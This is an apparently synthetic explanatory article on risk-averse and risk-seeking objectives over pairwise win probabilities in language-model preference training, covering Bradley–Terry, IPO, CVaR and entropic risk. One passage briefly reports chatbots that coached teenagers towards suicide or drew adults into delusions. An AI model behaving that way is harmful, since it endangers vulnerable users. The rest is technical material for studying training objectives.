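# Risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives over pairwise win probabilities in language model training

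## What is a win rate, and what does averaging it hide?

In preference training, developers train a language model to give responses that people prefer to others. This stage comes after pretraining on large amounts of text, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each record in the data holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a judgment of which is better, made by a person or by another model standing in for people. Because responses are judged only against each other, the data contain no absolute measure of quality.

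A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a response, or a whole model, wins. Preference training usually aims for a high average win rate or something close to it. The average hides how wins and losses are distributed across rivals. A response can reach 60% by winning about 60% of the time against every rival, or by nearly always beating some and usually losing to others. Risk-sensitive training replaces the average with a risk measure, a rule that turns a varying win probability into one number and can account for how much it varies as well as how high it is.

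### Preference probability and expected win rate

For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the preference probability P(y beats y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over people, where each judge counts as 1 if they prefer y and 0 if they prefer y′. If 70 in every 100 judges would pick y, P is 0.7. We can't observe P directly. A dataset contains only single verdicts, each favoring y with probability P, so training has to use those verdicts or a preference model, a network that has learned to predict them.

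Since a judge must choose one of the two,

P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1,

and a response scores 1/2 against an exact copy of itself.

The opponent distribution, μ, is the distribution from which the opposing responses come. It can be a fixed model, often the one that training starts from, or it can be the very model in training, in which case the opponent changes as training goes on. The expected win rate of y is the average of its preference probabilities over opponents:

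w(y) = E[P(y beats Y′)], with Y′ drawn from μ.

To get a win rate for a whole model, we average again, over the model's own responses and over prompts. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting and treat it as a probability distribution π(y) over responses to each prompt. The win rate means little unless we know the opponents. For example, any policy, good or bad, scores exactly 1/2 against itself, because each pair of responses is equally likely in either order and the win probabilities for the two orders sum to 1.

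### The Bradley–Terry model

Most RLHF simplifies the table of preference probabilities by assuming that each response has a score r(y), and that only the difference between scores matters:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) compares its scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. In standard RLHF, a network called a reward model learns the scores, and training then raises the policy's expected score.

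The assumption requires more than a consistent ranking. Under it, the odds P/(1 − P) equal exp(r(y) − r(y′)), so odds multiply along a chain. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in *Preference learning made easy*: if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability of about 0.778 (odds of 1.5 times 7/3, which is 3.5). If judges choose A over C 65% of the time instead, no set of scores fits the data, even though the ranking A, B, C is still consistent.

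A reward model also cannot represent cyclic preferences, since r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have such preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces these cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do. Munos and colleagues construct a population with three types of judge, in equal numbers, and three responses. One type always prefers y₂ to y₁, another always prefers y₁ to y₃, and the third always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type chooses between the other pairs by tossing a coin. In the pooled population, y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3. A reward model does badly here. If the judges who prefer y₂ to y₁ are very slightly rarer than the other types, y₁ gets the highest score and a policy that maximises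 expected reward produces only y₁. If they are very slightly more common, it produces only y₂. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says theorists mostly accept the restriction because it simplifies derivations, but counts the forced transitivity as a decisive disadvantage.

Under Bradley–Terry, if one response has a better chance than another against some opponent, it has a better chance against every opponent. For risk over opponents, this less well-known consequence of the model matters more than cycles do. It holds because if r(y) > r(z), then r(y) − r(y′) > r(z) − r(y′) for every opponent y′, and σ is increasing, so y is more likely than z to beat y′. Zhang and Ranganath prove the matching result for policies, that under Bradley–Terry the same policy maximises the win rate against every opponent distribution. How one summarises performance across opponents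 therefore hardly matters, at least for finding the best response, until real preferences depart from the model.

### The KL penalty and the policy that results

A policy that maximised w(y) and nothing else would put all its probability on one response, the one with the highest estimate. Estimates of P are unreliable for responses unlike those in the data, so developers hold the policy near a reference policy π_ref, normally the model that training starts from. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for this: the preference model is more accurate on the kind of responses the reference produces, and the reference may be a policy that developers already know to be safe. The usual device is a penalty of weight β on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

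KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives.

With a fixed opponent distribution the best policy has a closed form. For one prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) w(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Take −β outside the sum and write w(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(w(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β)) ].

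The denominator does not sum to 1 over responses, so divide it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β), and call the result π\*:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z π\*(y) for the denominator leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π\* is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its expected win rate divided by β. Because the weights do not depend on the spread of a response's win probabilities, π\* is the risk-neutral optimum.

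At β = 0.1, if one response's expected win rate is ten percentage points higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e, about 2.7. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, this factor cannot exceed exp(1/β), a bound that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues emphasise. RLHF under Bradley–Terry instead averages the logit of P, log[P/(1 − P)], which is infinite at P = 1. A response that always loses to its rival then gets probability zero whatever β is, so the penalty is no longer effective. This can easily happen with small samples. If the true P is 0.8, three verdicts out of three will favour the better response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512), and the observed win rate will be 1. For this reason, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses P untransformed.

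### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference learning should centre on win rate. They start from the fact that a preference dataset consists of a distribution of prompts, two sources of responses, and the judges' verdicts. Developers choose the prompts and the sources, so only the verdicts come from outside. Zhang and Ranganath then ask how one could score a model from this data without further assumptions.

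Suppose the score for a model against its opponents must satisfy two conditions. Preference-consistency requires that, for a single prompt, response y and opposing response y′, the score be a strictly increasing function h of P(y beats y′), the probability that y is preferred. Prevalence-consistency requires the score to be linear in each of the distributions of prompts, model responses and opposing responses. For example, if the opponents are a 70/30 mixture of two models, the score against the mixture must be the 70/30 mixture of the scores against each model. Any discrete distribution is a mixture of single points, so linearity makes every score a weighted average of single-point scores, which preference-consistency requires to be h(P(y beats y′)). The score must therefore be the average of h(P(y beats y′)) over prompts, responses and opposing responses. This average is the expected win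 rate if h(p) = p, and the RLHF reward up to a constant if h is the logit and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The theorem is sound, and some popular methods fail its test. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to recorded pairs without a separate reward model. Zhang and Ranganath construct cases in which one policy has a better DPO loss than another but a worse win rate. But the theorem's conclusion depends on the score being linear in the opponents, and a risk measure over opponents gives up that condition. Zhang and Ranganath defend the condition by arguing that a score without it does not compare the model to the chosen opponents. This seems right about a score that ignores μ, but it is much less persuasive against one that takes μ as given and then gives more weight to the match-ups that go badly.

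In their experiments, they trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two preference datasets with a judge model as the ground truth, and varied h, β and the method of estimating P. No choice of h was consistently best. The training loss that a run reached predicted its win rate on test prompts (a rank correlation with p below 0.0001), while β and the method of estimating P did not (p = 0.13 and 0.97). In one run with the ground-truth judge, plain win rate as the objective and β = 1, the trained model won only 45% of contests against the model it started from. The exact optimum would win at least 50%, because the starting model already scores 1/2 against itself and incurs no penalty. A difference between two trained models may therefore be due more to how well the optimiser worked than to the objective, and this applies to risk-sensitive objectives as much as to any other.

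### What the average hides

In an invented example, a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and two opponent responses come up equally often, one rambling and one short and precise. Response A is a plain, correct paragraph. Response B is a vivid analogy that leaves out the mechanism.

| | Against the rambling response | Against the precise response | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
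| Response B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both have an expected win rate of 0.6, so both get the factor exp(0.6/β) in the formula for π\*. Training therefore leaves their relative odds the same as under the reference policy.

Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce this table. A does equally well against both opponents, so the opponents would need equal scores. B would then have to do equally well against both too, but it doesn't. This can happen even without a cycle in the preferences. If A beats B and the precise response beats the rambling one, the four responses have a consistent order from best to worst of A, precise, B, rambling.

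B's average also depends on an assumption about the mix of opponents. B's expected win rate is 0.66 if the rambling response makes up 60% of them, but 0.54 if it makes up 40%. A's stays at 0.6 in both cases. At β = 0.1, the relative weighting favours B by 1.8 to 1 in the first case and A by the same ratio in the second. Developers choose the opponents used in training, and the mix may be different later.

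Zhang and Ranganath's function h can break the tie in favour of either A or B, depending on which h is chosen. Averaging log P puts A ahead (−0.51 against −0.65). Averaging the logit, as RLHF in effect does, puts B ahead (0.67 against 0.41), because the logit heavily rewards lopsided wins. Both scores meet Zhang and Ranganath's two conditions, so their theorem does not by itself favour the plain average over a more cautious score.

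Averaging hides even more when preferences are cyclic. In the population of Munos and colleagues, each of three responses wins 2/3 of its contests with one rival and 1/3 with the other. Each therefore has an expected win rate of exactly 1/2 against a uniform mixture of the three, just as it would if the responses were interchangeable. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly argues that picking the response with the highest Borda score conceals a lack of consensus. The Borda score is a tally from voting theory that ranks responses in the same order as their expected win rate against uniform opponents.

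*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) bases the most direct case for risk-sensitive preference training on what the mean win rate hides. It contrasts policies that have the same mean win rate but very different tails, and points out that a response some people love and others loathe looks, on average, like one that everyone finds acceptable. That is true, but disagreement among people is different from a response doing well against some rival responses and badly against others.

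A win can depend on the opponent, as in the table, where the prompt, the response and the pool of judges are all fixed. It can also depend on the judge, since people may disagree about the same two responses, or on the prompt, since a model may be strong on recipes and weak on medical questions. Finally, it can depend on the policy's random sampling, since a model asked the same thing twice may give a good response and then a poor one. Horwitz and colleagues allow for risk from all four sources but focus mainly on the opponent.

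If 60% of judges prefer a response to any alternative and 40% would never choose it, its preference probability is 0.6 against every opponent, the same as Response A's row. A risk measure over opponents will treat this divisive response as steady, because P already averages over judges. Ordinary preference data may not be enough to undo that averaging. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* restates a result of Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden mixture of judge types.

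Users also never see the opposing responses. Horwitz and colleagues open with chatbots that coached teenagers towards suicide or drew adults into delusions, which are failures with particular people on particular prompts. A heavy loss to some opponent is only indirect evidence of such harm, because it shows that most judges would have preferred another available response, not that the given response did damage. Opponent risk is still worth considering. Horwitz and colleagues single it out because it changes the game itself when the opponent is also learning. It is also the easiest kind of variation for developers to measure, since a preference model can compare one response with as many sampled opponents as they will pay for, without any record of who the judges were.

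## Which risk measures can be applied to a win probability?

Suppose two responses to the same prompt, S and G, each face two types of opposing response that come up equally often. S beats either type with probability 0.60. G beats the first type with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.35. G has the higher expected win rate, 0.65 compared with 0.60, but it usually loses to the second type, which makes up half of its opponents.

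For any response y, let X be P(y beats Y′), where the opponent Y′ is drawn from μ, so X varies only with the opponent. Applying a risk measure R to X gives the risk-adjusted win rate of y, which is the expected win rate when R is the mean. Some choices of R give absurd scores. Mathematical finance has a standard set of conditions for ruling these out, though papers in that field use different sign conventions.

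### The sign convention and the axioms

A win probability is a gain, so for every R below, a larger X is better and so is a larger R(X). Sign conventions differ between papers. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025) applies its measure to a profit, and a larger measure means more risk, so an extra m in cash lowers the measure by m. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (Bonalli, Bonnet-Weill and Pfeiffer, 2025) in effect starts from losses, so a larger X and a larger measure are both bad. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) scores profits with a utility, and larger values of both are better.

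Monotonicity requires that if one response does at least as well as another against every opponent, its score is at least as high. The mean minus a multiple of the variance violates this requirement. G's win probabilities against the two types are 0.35 and 0.95, with mean 0.65 and variance 0.09. With a multiplier of 5, G scores 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. A response that wins 30% of the time against both types has no variance and scores 0.30, although G does better against each type.

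Translation invariance requires R(X + c) = R(X) + c for any constant c, so gaining five percentage points against every opponent raises the score by exactly five points. If also R(0) = 0, as with every measure here, a response that wins with probability p against everyone scores p. R(X) is therefore in the units of a win rate, and G's score is the constant win rate that would be equally good under the measure. Averaging log P amounts to using the geometric mean, which is not translation invariant. G's geometric mean is √(0.95 × 0.35) = 0.577, and subtracting 0.050 from both win probabilities lowers it by 0.057.

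Concavity concerns mixtures. For two win probabilities X₁ and X₂ and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires

R(λX₁ + (1 − λ)X₂) ≥ λR(X₁) + (1 − λ)R(X₂).

Let H have the reverse of G's win probabilities, 0.35 against the first type and 0.95 against the second. A policy that chooses G or H with equal probability beats each type with probability 0.65. Under a concave measure, these equal win probabilities score at least as high as the average of G's and H's scores. Horwitz and colleagues score each response separately and then average the scores over the policy, so their objective doesn't reward this kind of hedging.

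Positive homogeneity requires R(λX) = λR(X) for λ ≥ 0. In finance, this means that doubling a position doubles its risk. For win probabilities, the property is more useful for analyzing noisy judges. Suppose that in a share ε of comparisons the judge tosses a coin instead of reading the responses. Every win probability P then becomes (1 − ε)P + ε/2. A measure that is homogeneous and translation-invariant changes in the same way, to (1 − ε)R(X) + ε/2, so the noise can't reorder the responses.

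Superadditivity requires R(X₁ + X₂) ≥ R(X₁) + R(X₂). The sum of two win probabilities can exceed 1, so this axiom has no direct meaning here. But if R is homogeneous, superadditivity is equivalent to concavity, and halving both sides of the inequality gives the case λ = 1/2.

A coherent risk measure, as introduced by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath in 1999, is monotone, translation-invariant, positively homogeneous and superadditive. In 2002, Föllmer and Schied formalised a wider class, the convex risk measures. As Arratia and Gzyl (2020) explain in *Portfolio optimization in incomplete markets and price constraints determined by maximum entropy*, this class keeps monotonicity and translation invariance but replaces the other two axioms with convexity. The term "convex" applies when the measure quantifies risk; when larger values are better, the same requirement is concavity.

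The change of sign is easy to get wrong. Horwitz and colleagues define a convex risk measure by convexity, monotonicity (R(X) ≥ R(Y) whenever X ≤ Y) and translation invariance (R(X + c) = R(X) + c). For X = 0 and Y = 1, monotonicity gives R(0) ≥ R(1), while translation invariance gives R(1) = R(0) + 1. Together these require R(0) ≥ R(0) + 1, so no function satisfies the definition.

Reversing the monotonicity condition removes the contradiction, but concavity must also replace convexity. Bonalli and colleagues use an increasing, translation-invariant, convex measure for losses, and applying such a measure to win probabilities rewards spread instead of penalising it. The mistake is confined to the definition. The formulas that Horwitz and colleagues give for CVaR and entropic risk, the two measures in their main experiments, are increasing and concave, as they should be.

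### CVaR, entropic risk and the expected minimum

Conditional value at risk at level α, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share α of win probabilities. If q(u) is the u-quantile of X, meaning the level below which a share u of its values lies, then

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du.

CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the lowest win probability as α falls towards 0. At α = 0.5, G's worst half consists of its contests with the second type, so its CVaR is 0.35. At α = 0.75, the tail includes that half plus another quarter of all contests, drawn from the first type, so its CVaR is (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.95)/0.75 = 0.55.

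Cherrat and colleagues point out that averaging every outcome at or below the α-quantile does not always give the average of the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 0.75, G's quantile is 0.95. Its win probabilities against both opponent types are at or below that value, so the shortcut returns the plain mean of 0.65. The difference matters whenever there are few opponents. Authors also define the level differently. Bonalli and colleagues use the share of outcomes they leave out, so their 0.75 corresponds to α = 0.25 here.

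A second formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, avoids sorting:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − X, 0)] }.

The formula takes a threshold b and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. Any α-quantile is an optimal choice of b. For G at α = 0.5, every b from 0.35 to 0.95 gives a value of 0.35. The formula is convenient for training because it turns a tail average into an ordinary expectation with one extra number to optimise.

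Aichele and colleagues note that the quantile, which finance calls value at risk (up to sign), isn't coherent because it can penalise diversification. Suppose there are ten equally likely opponent types. One response wins 20% of the time against type one and 60% against the rest, and another wins 20% against type two and 60% against the rest. The 15% quantile is 0.60 for each. Choosing between them by coin toss wins 40% of the time against both types, which together make up 20% of opponents, so the quantile drops to 0.40. CVaR at the same level rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

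Entropic risk with parameter τ is

Ent_τ(X) = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)].

For τ above 0, the exponential gives low win probabilities extra weight. For small τ, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

Ent_τ(X) ≈ E[X] − (τ/2) Var(X).

At τ = 1, the approximation gives G a value of 0.605, close to the exact value of 0.606. At τ = 10, it gives 0.20, while the exact value is 0.419. The approximate value of 0.20 is below G's worst win probability. Exact entropic risk is monotone and never falls below the worst case, which it approaches as τ grows.

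The effect of τ depends on the scale of X. Since win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma implies that entropic risk is at most τ/8 below the mean. At τ = 0.1, a response's score therefore falls by at most 1.25 percentage points, however much its win probability varies. Horwitz and colleagues tried τ = 1, 2, 5 and 10.

Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, because it isn't positively homogeneous. With the noisy judge described earlier, a short calculation gives

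Ent_τ((1 − ε)X + ε/2) = (1 − ε) Ent_τ′(X) + ε/2, where τ′ = (1 − ε)τ.

Noise therefore acts like a lower τ. At τ = 1.3 with a noiseless judge, S scores 0.600 and G scores 0.593. If the judge answers at random in one comparison out of five, τ′ is 1.04 and G scores higher than S, 0.583 to 0.580. A value of τ chosen with one judge may be too mild or too severe with another.

Entropic risk is related to the function h in Zhang and Ranganath's theorem. It is the constant win rate that gives the same average of h(p) = −exp(−τp) as X does. This h is strictly increasing, so the average meets both of their conditions on a preference score. Taking the logarithm afterwards breaks their linearity condition, but it changes only the gaps between scores, not the order of the responses. Ranking single responses by entropic risk against fixed opponents is therefore compatible with their argument.

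The last of the three measures is the expected minimum of k draws, which is the expected value of the lowest win probability among k independently sampled opponents. With two draws, G's minimum is 0.95 if both opponents are of the first type, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.35 otherwise, so its score is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.50. With eight draws, its score is 0.352. The expected minimum is coherent. It is superadditive because the minimum of X₁ + X₂ over the draws is never less than the minimum of X₁ plus the minimum of X₂, and the other axioms follow directly from the definition.

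The smallest of k draws exceeds x only if all k of them do, so the expected minimum gives the u-quantile a weight of k(1 − u)^(k−1). Cherrat and colleagues list this weighting as "dual power". The weight decreases gradually from the worst opponents to the best, whereas CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to the rest. The expected minimum of two draws is also an average of CVaRs over all levels, with weight 2α on level α. This illustrates a theorem of Kusuoka that Bonalli and colleagues discuss. In our sign convention, the theorem is essentially that every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of X is a worst case over such averages.

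All three measures are translation-invariant. Adding c to every win probability adds c to every quantile, and so to any average of quantiles, such as CVaR. It also adds c to the minimum of any k draws. In entropic risk, it multiplies the expectation by exp(−τc), and taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/τ turns that factor into an added c.

Mild risk aversion can still favour G over the steadier S, because G's mean is five points higher. CVaR ranks S above G only for α below about 0.86, and entropic risk does so only for τ above about 1.13. The expected minimum ranks S above G for k ≥ 2.

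### The dual form: an adversary who chooses the opponents

Aichele and colleagues restate a theorem that gives coherent measures a concrete meaning. With the sign reversed, it says that R is coherent exactly when there is a set Q of probability distributions such that

R(X) = min over q in Q of E_q[X].

Here each q in Q is an alternative distribution over opponents. A coherent risk-adjusted win rate is therefore the lowest expected win rate against any distribution in Q. A larger Q makes the measure more cautious.

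For CVaR, the adversary can increase any opponent's share by a factor of at most 1/α, so Q contains every q with q(y′) ≤ μ(y′)/α. Against G at α = 0.5, the adversary doubles the share of the second type from 0.5 to 1, and the expected win rate falls to 0.35. By choosing α, the developer is in effect guessing how far the opponents in μ might be from the ones that matter.

For entropic risk, the adversary can choose any distribution that μ supports but has to pay for moving away from μ:

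Ent_τ(X) = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/τ) KL(q ‖ μ) }.

This is the problem that gave π\*, with the sign of the win probability reversed, μ in place of π_ref and 1/τ in place of β. The same algebra gives the adversary's best choice,

q\*(y′) = μ(y′) exp(−τP(y beats y′)) / E[exp(−τX)],

and a minimum of −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)], which is the entropic formula.

Each opponent's share thus shrinks exponentially as y's chance of beating it rises. For G, the second type's share rises from 50% to 65% at τ = 1 and to 99.8% at τ = 10. At τ = 10, G's score of 0.419 is the sum of its expected win rate against that mix, 0.351, and the adversary's penalty, 0.068. An entropic score is therefore somewhat higher than the win rate against the reweighted opponents, so it isn't directly comparable with a CVaR score.

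Horwitz and colleagues use the dual form to study convergence, but they group entropic risk with the coherent measures and subtract the divergence where they should add it. With that sign, the adversary would gain by moving away from μ. At a KL weight of 1/10, it could put all the probability on one type and lower the score by (log 2)/10, about 0.07. S would then score 0.53 despite winning 60% of the time against everyone.

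A related slip affects a variant that they propose for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that scores each response relative to others sampled from the same model. The adversary's penalty there is KL(μ ‖ q), with the two distributions swapped. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(y′) = μ(y′) / (τ(ν + P(y beats y′))),

where the constant ν makes the shares sum to 1. Horwitz and colleagues have a minus sign in front of P. For G at τ = 10, the correct formula puts 92% of the weight on the type that usually beats G, while theirs puts 92% on the type that G usually beats. They describe the weights as favouring hard match-ups, so the error is in the formula rather than the intention. Their experiments don't use this variant, but anyone implementing it from the paper would train a risk-seeking model.

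### The risk-seeking versions

Every risk-averse measure R has a risk-seeking counterpart, −R(−X), which equals 1 − R(1 − X) by translation invariance. Since 1 − X is the opponent's chance of winning, the risk-seeking score of y is one minus the risk-averse score of its opponents' win probabilities.

The mirror image of CVaR is the upper-tail mean, the average of the top fraction α of win probabilities. The mirror image of entropic risk is the same expression with τ negative. The expected minimum of k draws becomes the expected maximum. All three remain monotone and translation-invariant, but they are convex instead of concave, so none is coherent. In the dual form, an ally replaces the adversary and shifts the mix towards opponents that y beats. Horwitz and colleagues note that, for risk over categories of harm, the wrong sign in the exponent likewise produces optimism instead of robustness.

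| Measure | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Expected minimum of two draws | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Entropic, τ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.606 |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 0.60 | 0.419 |
| Upper-tail mean, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Expected maximum of two draws | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Entropic, τ = −10 | 0.60 | 0.881 |

S scores 0.60 throughout because its win probability never varies. G's score ranges from its win probability in its worst match-up to that in its best. Hedging also changes from an advantage to a disadvantage. G and its mirror image H each have an upper-tail mean of 0.95, but a coin toss between them has a win probability of 0.65 against both types, so it scores only 0.65. The effect of these scores on a trained policy depends on the loss in which they are used.

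### Why the measure must act on probabilities, not verdicts

Applying the risk measure directly to the wins and losses recorded in a preference dataset doesn't work. Let W be the result of one contest with a freshly drawn opponent and judge, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The probability that W = 1 is the average of P(y beats Y′) over opponents, which is the expected win rate p. Since W can only be 0 or 1, p determines its whole distribution.

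Any law-invariant measure, meaning one that depends only on the distribution of its input, therefore reduces to a function f(p) when applied to W. All the measures above are law-invariant. If a measure is also monotone, f never decreases, so the measure cannot rank S above G on verdicts, however risk-averse it is.

For CVaR we can work out f by filling the worst share α of contests with losses first. Losses make up 1 − p of all contests. If that is at least α, the whole tail consists of losses and the score is 0. Otherwise the tail contains a share p − 1 + α of wins, so

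CVaR_α(W) = max(0, (p − 1 + α)/α).

At α = 0.5, G scores 0.30 and S scores 0.20, whereas S led by 0.60 to 0.35 when the measure was applied to probabilities. G also scores higher on entropic risk at τ = 10 (0.105 to 0.092) and on the expected minimum of two verdicts, which is p² (0.42 to 0.36).

Another drawback of the CVaR formula is that, at α = 0.25, every response with an expected win rate of 0.75 or less scores 0, so training would not favor the better responses in that range. Early in training, most responses could easily be in that range.

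Horwitz and colleagues say that the CVaR of a fair 0/1 outcome is 0 for any α between 0 and 1, but this is true only up to α = 0.5. At α = 0.8, it is 0.375. Their example still shows that the CVaRs of X and −X need not cancel, since the CVaR of −X at α = 0.8 is −0.625.

The function f does tell us a lot about the measure, if not about the response. Arratia and Gzyl cite a theorem of Wang and colleagues from insurance pricing, in which the price of an all-or-nothing loss, as a function of its probability, determines the price of every other loss. The counterpart here holds for measures that are weighted averages of quantiles, such as CVaR and the expected minimum, but not for entropic risk:

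R(X) = ∫₀¹ f(P(X > x)) dx.

G's win probability is always at least 0.35, and half the time it is 0.95, so R(G) = 0.35 + 0.6 f(0.5). For the mean, f(0.5) is 0.5 and the score is 0.65. For the expected minimum of two draws, it is 0.25 and the score is 0.50. For CVaR at α = 0.5, it is 0 and the score is 0.35. These measures differ for G only in f(0.5), the weight they give to a 50% chance. But the formula requires both of G's win probabilities, and a pool of verdicts against unidentified opponents gives only their average.

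Developers therefore need an estimate of P for each opposing response before they apply the risk measure, either from a preference model that outputs probabilities or from several judgments of the same pair. These estimates will have errors, and they also need to include values between 0 and 1. A single judge model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair makes every P either 0 or 1. X is then a 0/1 variable, and the risk-adjusted win rate depends only on the share of opponents that y beats. An overconfident preference model, with most of its outputs close to 0 or 1, has nearly the same effect, so changing α or τ will do little to change which responses rank highest.

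## How does a risk measure enter the training loss, and what policy results?

Training needs a loss that turns the responses' risk-adjusted win rates into a policy. The risk-adjusted win rate of response y, written R_y, is the value of R for the win probability P(y beats Y′) as the opponent Y′ varies over μ. The simplest approach is to replace the expected win rate w(y) with R_y in a loss that contains it. IPO, which uses untransformed win probabilities, has such a loss.

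### The risk-adjusted IPO loss

The risk-neutral optimum π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β)/Z contains a total Z over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. Dividing π\*(y) by π\*(y′) removes it. Let a(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of y. At the optimum, every pair of responses satisfies

a(y) − a(y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β.

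Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn this equation into a regression. Their loss is the average squared difference between its two sides. Horwitz and colleagues keep the regression and change the target:

L_R(π) = E[ ( a(y) − a(y′) − (R_y − R_y′)/β )² ].

The pairs (y, y′) come from a sampling distribution ρ, and the opponents inside R_y come from μ. These can be different distributions.

To get the gradient, give each response its own logit θ(y), so that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)), and hold the opponents fixed. Define the residual d(y) = θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − R_y/β. The normalising constants cancel in a(y) − a(y′), so the loss is E[(d(y) − d(y′))²]. Differentiating gives the formula in Horwitz and colleagues' paper,

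∇L_R = 2 Σ(ρ) (θ − θ_ref − R/β), with Σ(ρ) = E[(1_y − 1_y′)(1_y − 1_y′)ᵀ],

where 1_y is the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, and R is the vector of scores. In a gradient step, each sampled pair lowers the logit with the larger residual and raises the other by the same amount.

The loss is zero when all residuals are equal. Then θ(y) = θ_ref(y) + R_y/β plus a constant, and the constant disappears when the probabilities are normalised:

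π_R(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R_y/β) / Z_R.

If the logits can be set freely, this optimum is unique when ρ links every response to every other, directly or through a chain of pairs. In that case ρ affects how quickly training converges but not the policy it reaches. If no chain of pairs links two groups of responses, the loss doesn't determine the odds between them. A real network shares its parameters across responses and can't match every target, so ρ also determines which errors increase the loss most.

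The same policy maximises Σ π(y) R_y − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). The risk-neutral derivation uses only one fixed number per response, so R_y can replace w(y) throughout. For CVaR, entropic risk, the expected minimum and their risk-seeking versions, R_y lies between the worst and best win probabilities of y, and so between 0 and 1. Training therefore still can't multiply the odds between two responses by more than exp(1/β).

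The regression and the penalised objective have the same optimum but score other policies differently, and Zhang and Ranganath class IPO among the methods that don't directly optimise win rate. Suppose the target log-odds of G against S are −2.5, as for CVaR at α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 with a uniform reference. Policies at −4.5 and −0.5 both miss the target by 2, so they have the same regression loss. But the policy at −4.5 falls short of the best value of the penalised objective by 0.005, and the one at −0.5 by 0.036, about eight times as much. A partly trained policy has usually moved too little from the reference, so its regression loss understates how far it falls short of that best value.

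### Why recorded verdicts no longer suffice

Ordinary IPO never has to estimate w(y). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the difference of win rates with a single recorded verdict I, equal to 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise, and minimise

E[ ( a(y) − a(y′) − I/β )² ], with both y and y′ from μ.

This has the same minimum as the original regression, which isn't obvious, because for a given pair I is not an unbiased estimate of w(y) − w(y′). The two losses match only after averaging over pairs. Expanding the square, the only term that involves both the policy and the verdicts is the cross term. Averaging I over y′ gives w(y), and averaging it over y gives 1 − w(y′), so

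E[(a(y) − a(y′)) I] = E[a(y)w(y)] − E[a(y′)(1 − w(y′))] = 2E[a(y)w(y)] − E[a(y)].

The corresponding term in the original loss is 2E[a(y)w(y)] − 2E[a(y)]E[w(y)]. These are equal because responses from μ win half their contests with each other, which makes E[w(y)] equal to 1/2.

Each recorded pair can enter in both orders, once with I = 1 and once with I = 0. Averaging the two squares and dropping constants leaves, for a winner y_w and a loser y_l,

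[ β(a(y_w) − a(y_l)) − 1/2 ]²,

which is the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives for use on preference datasets. Each pair needs one verdict and no preference model.

This shortcut works only because w(y) is an average of verdicts, so it fails when a risk measure replaces that average. Replacing the constant 1/2 with c doesn't make the policy more cautious. The same expansion shows that the loss then has the optimum of ordinary IPO with β/(2c) instead of β, which only changes how far the policy moves. With a risk measure, the developer must again estimate P for each opposing response. Horwitz and colleagues do this by sampling eight opponents and combining the judge's probabilities.

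### The policies over S and G

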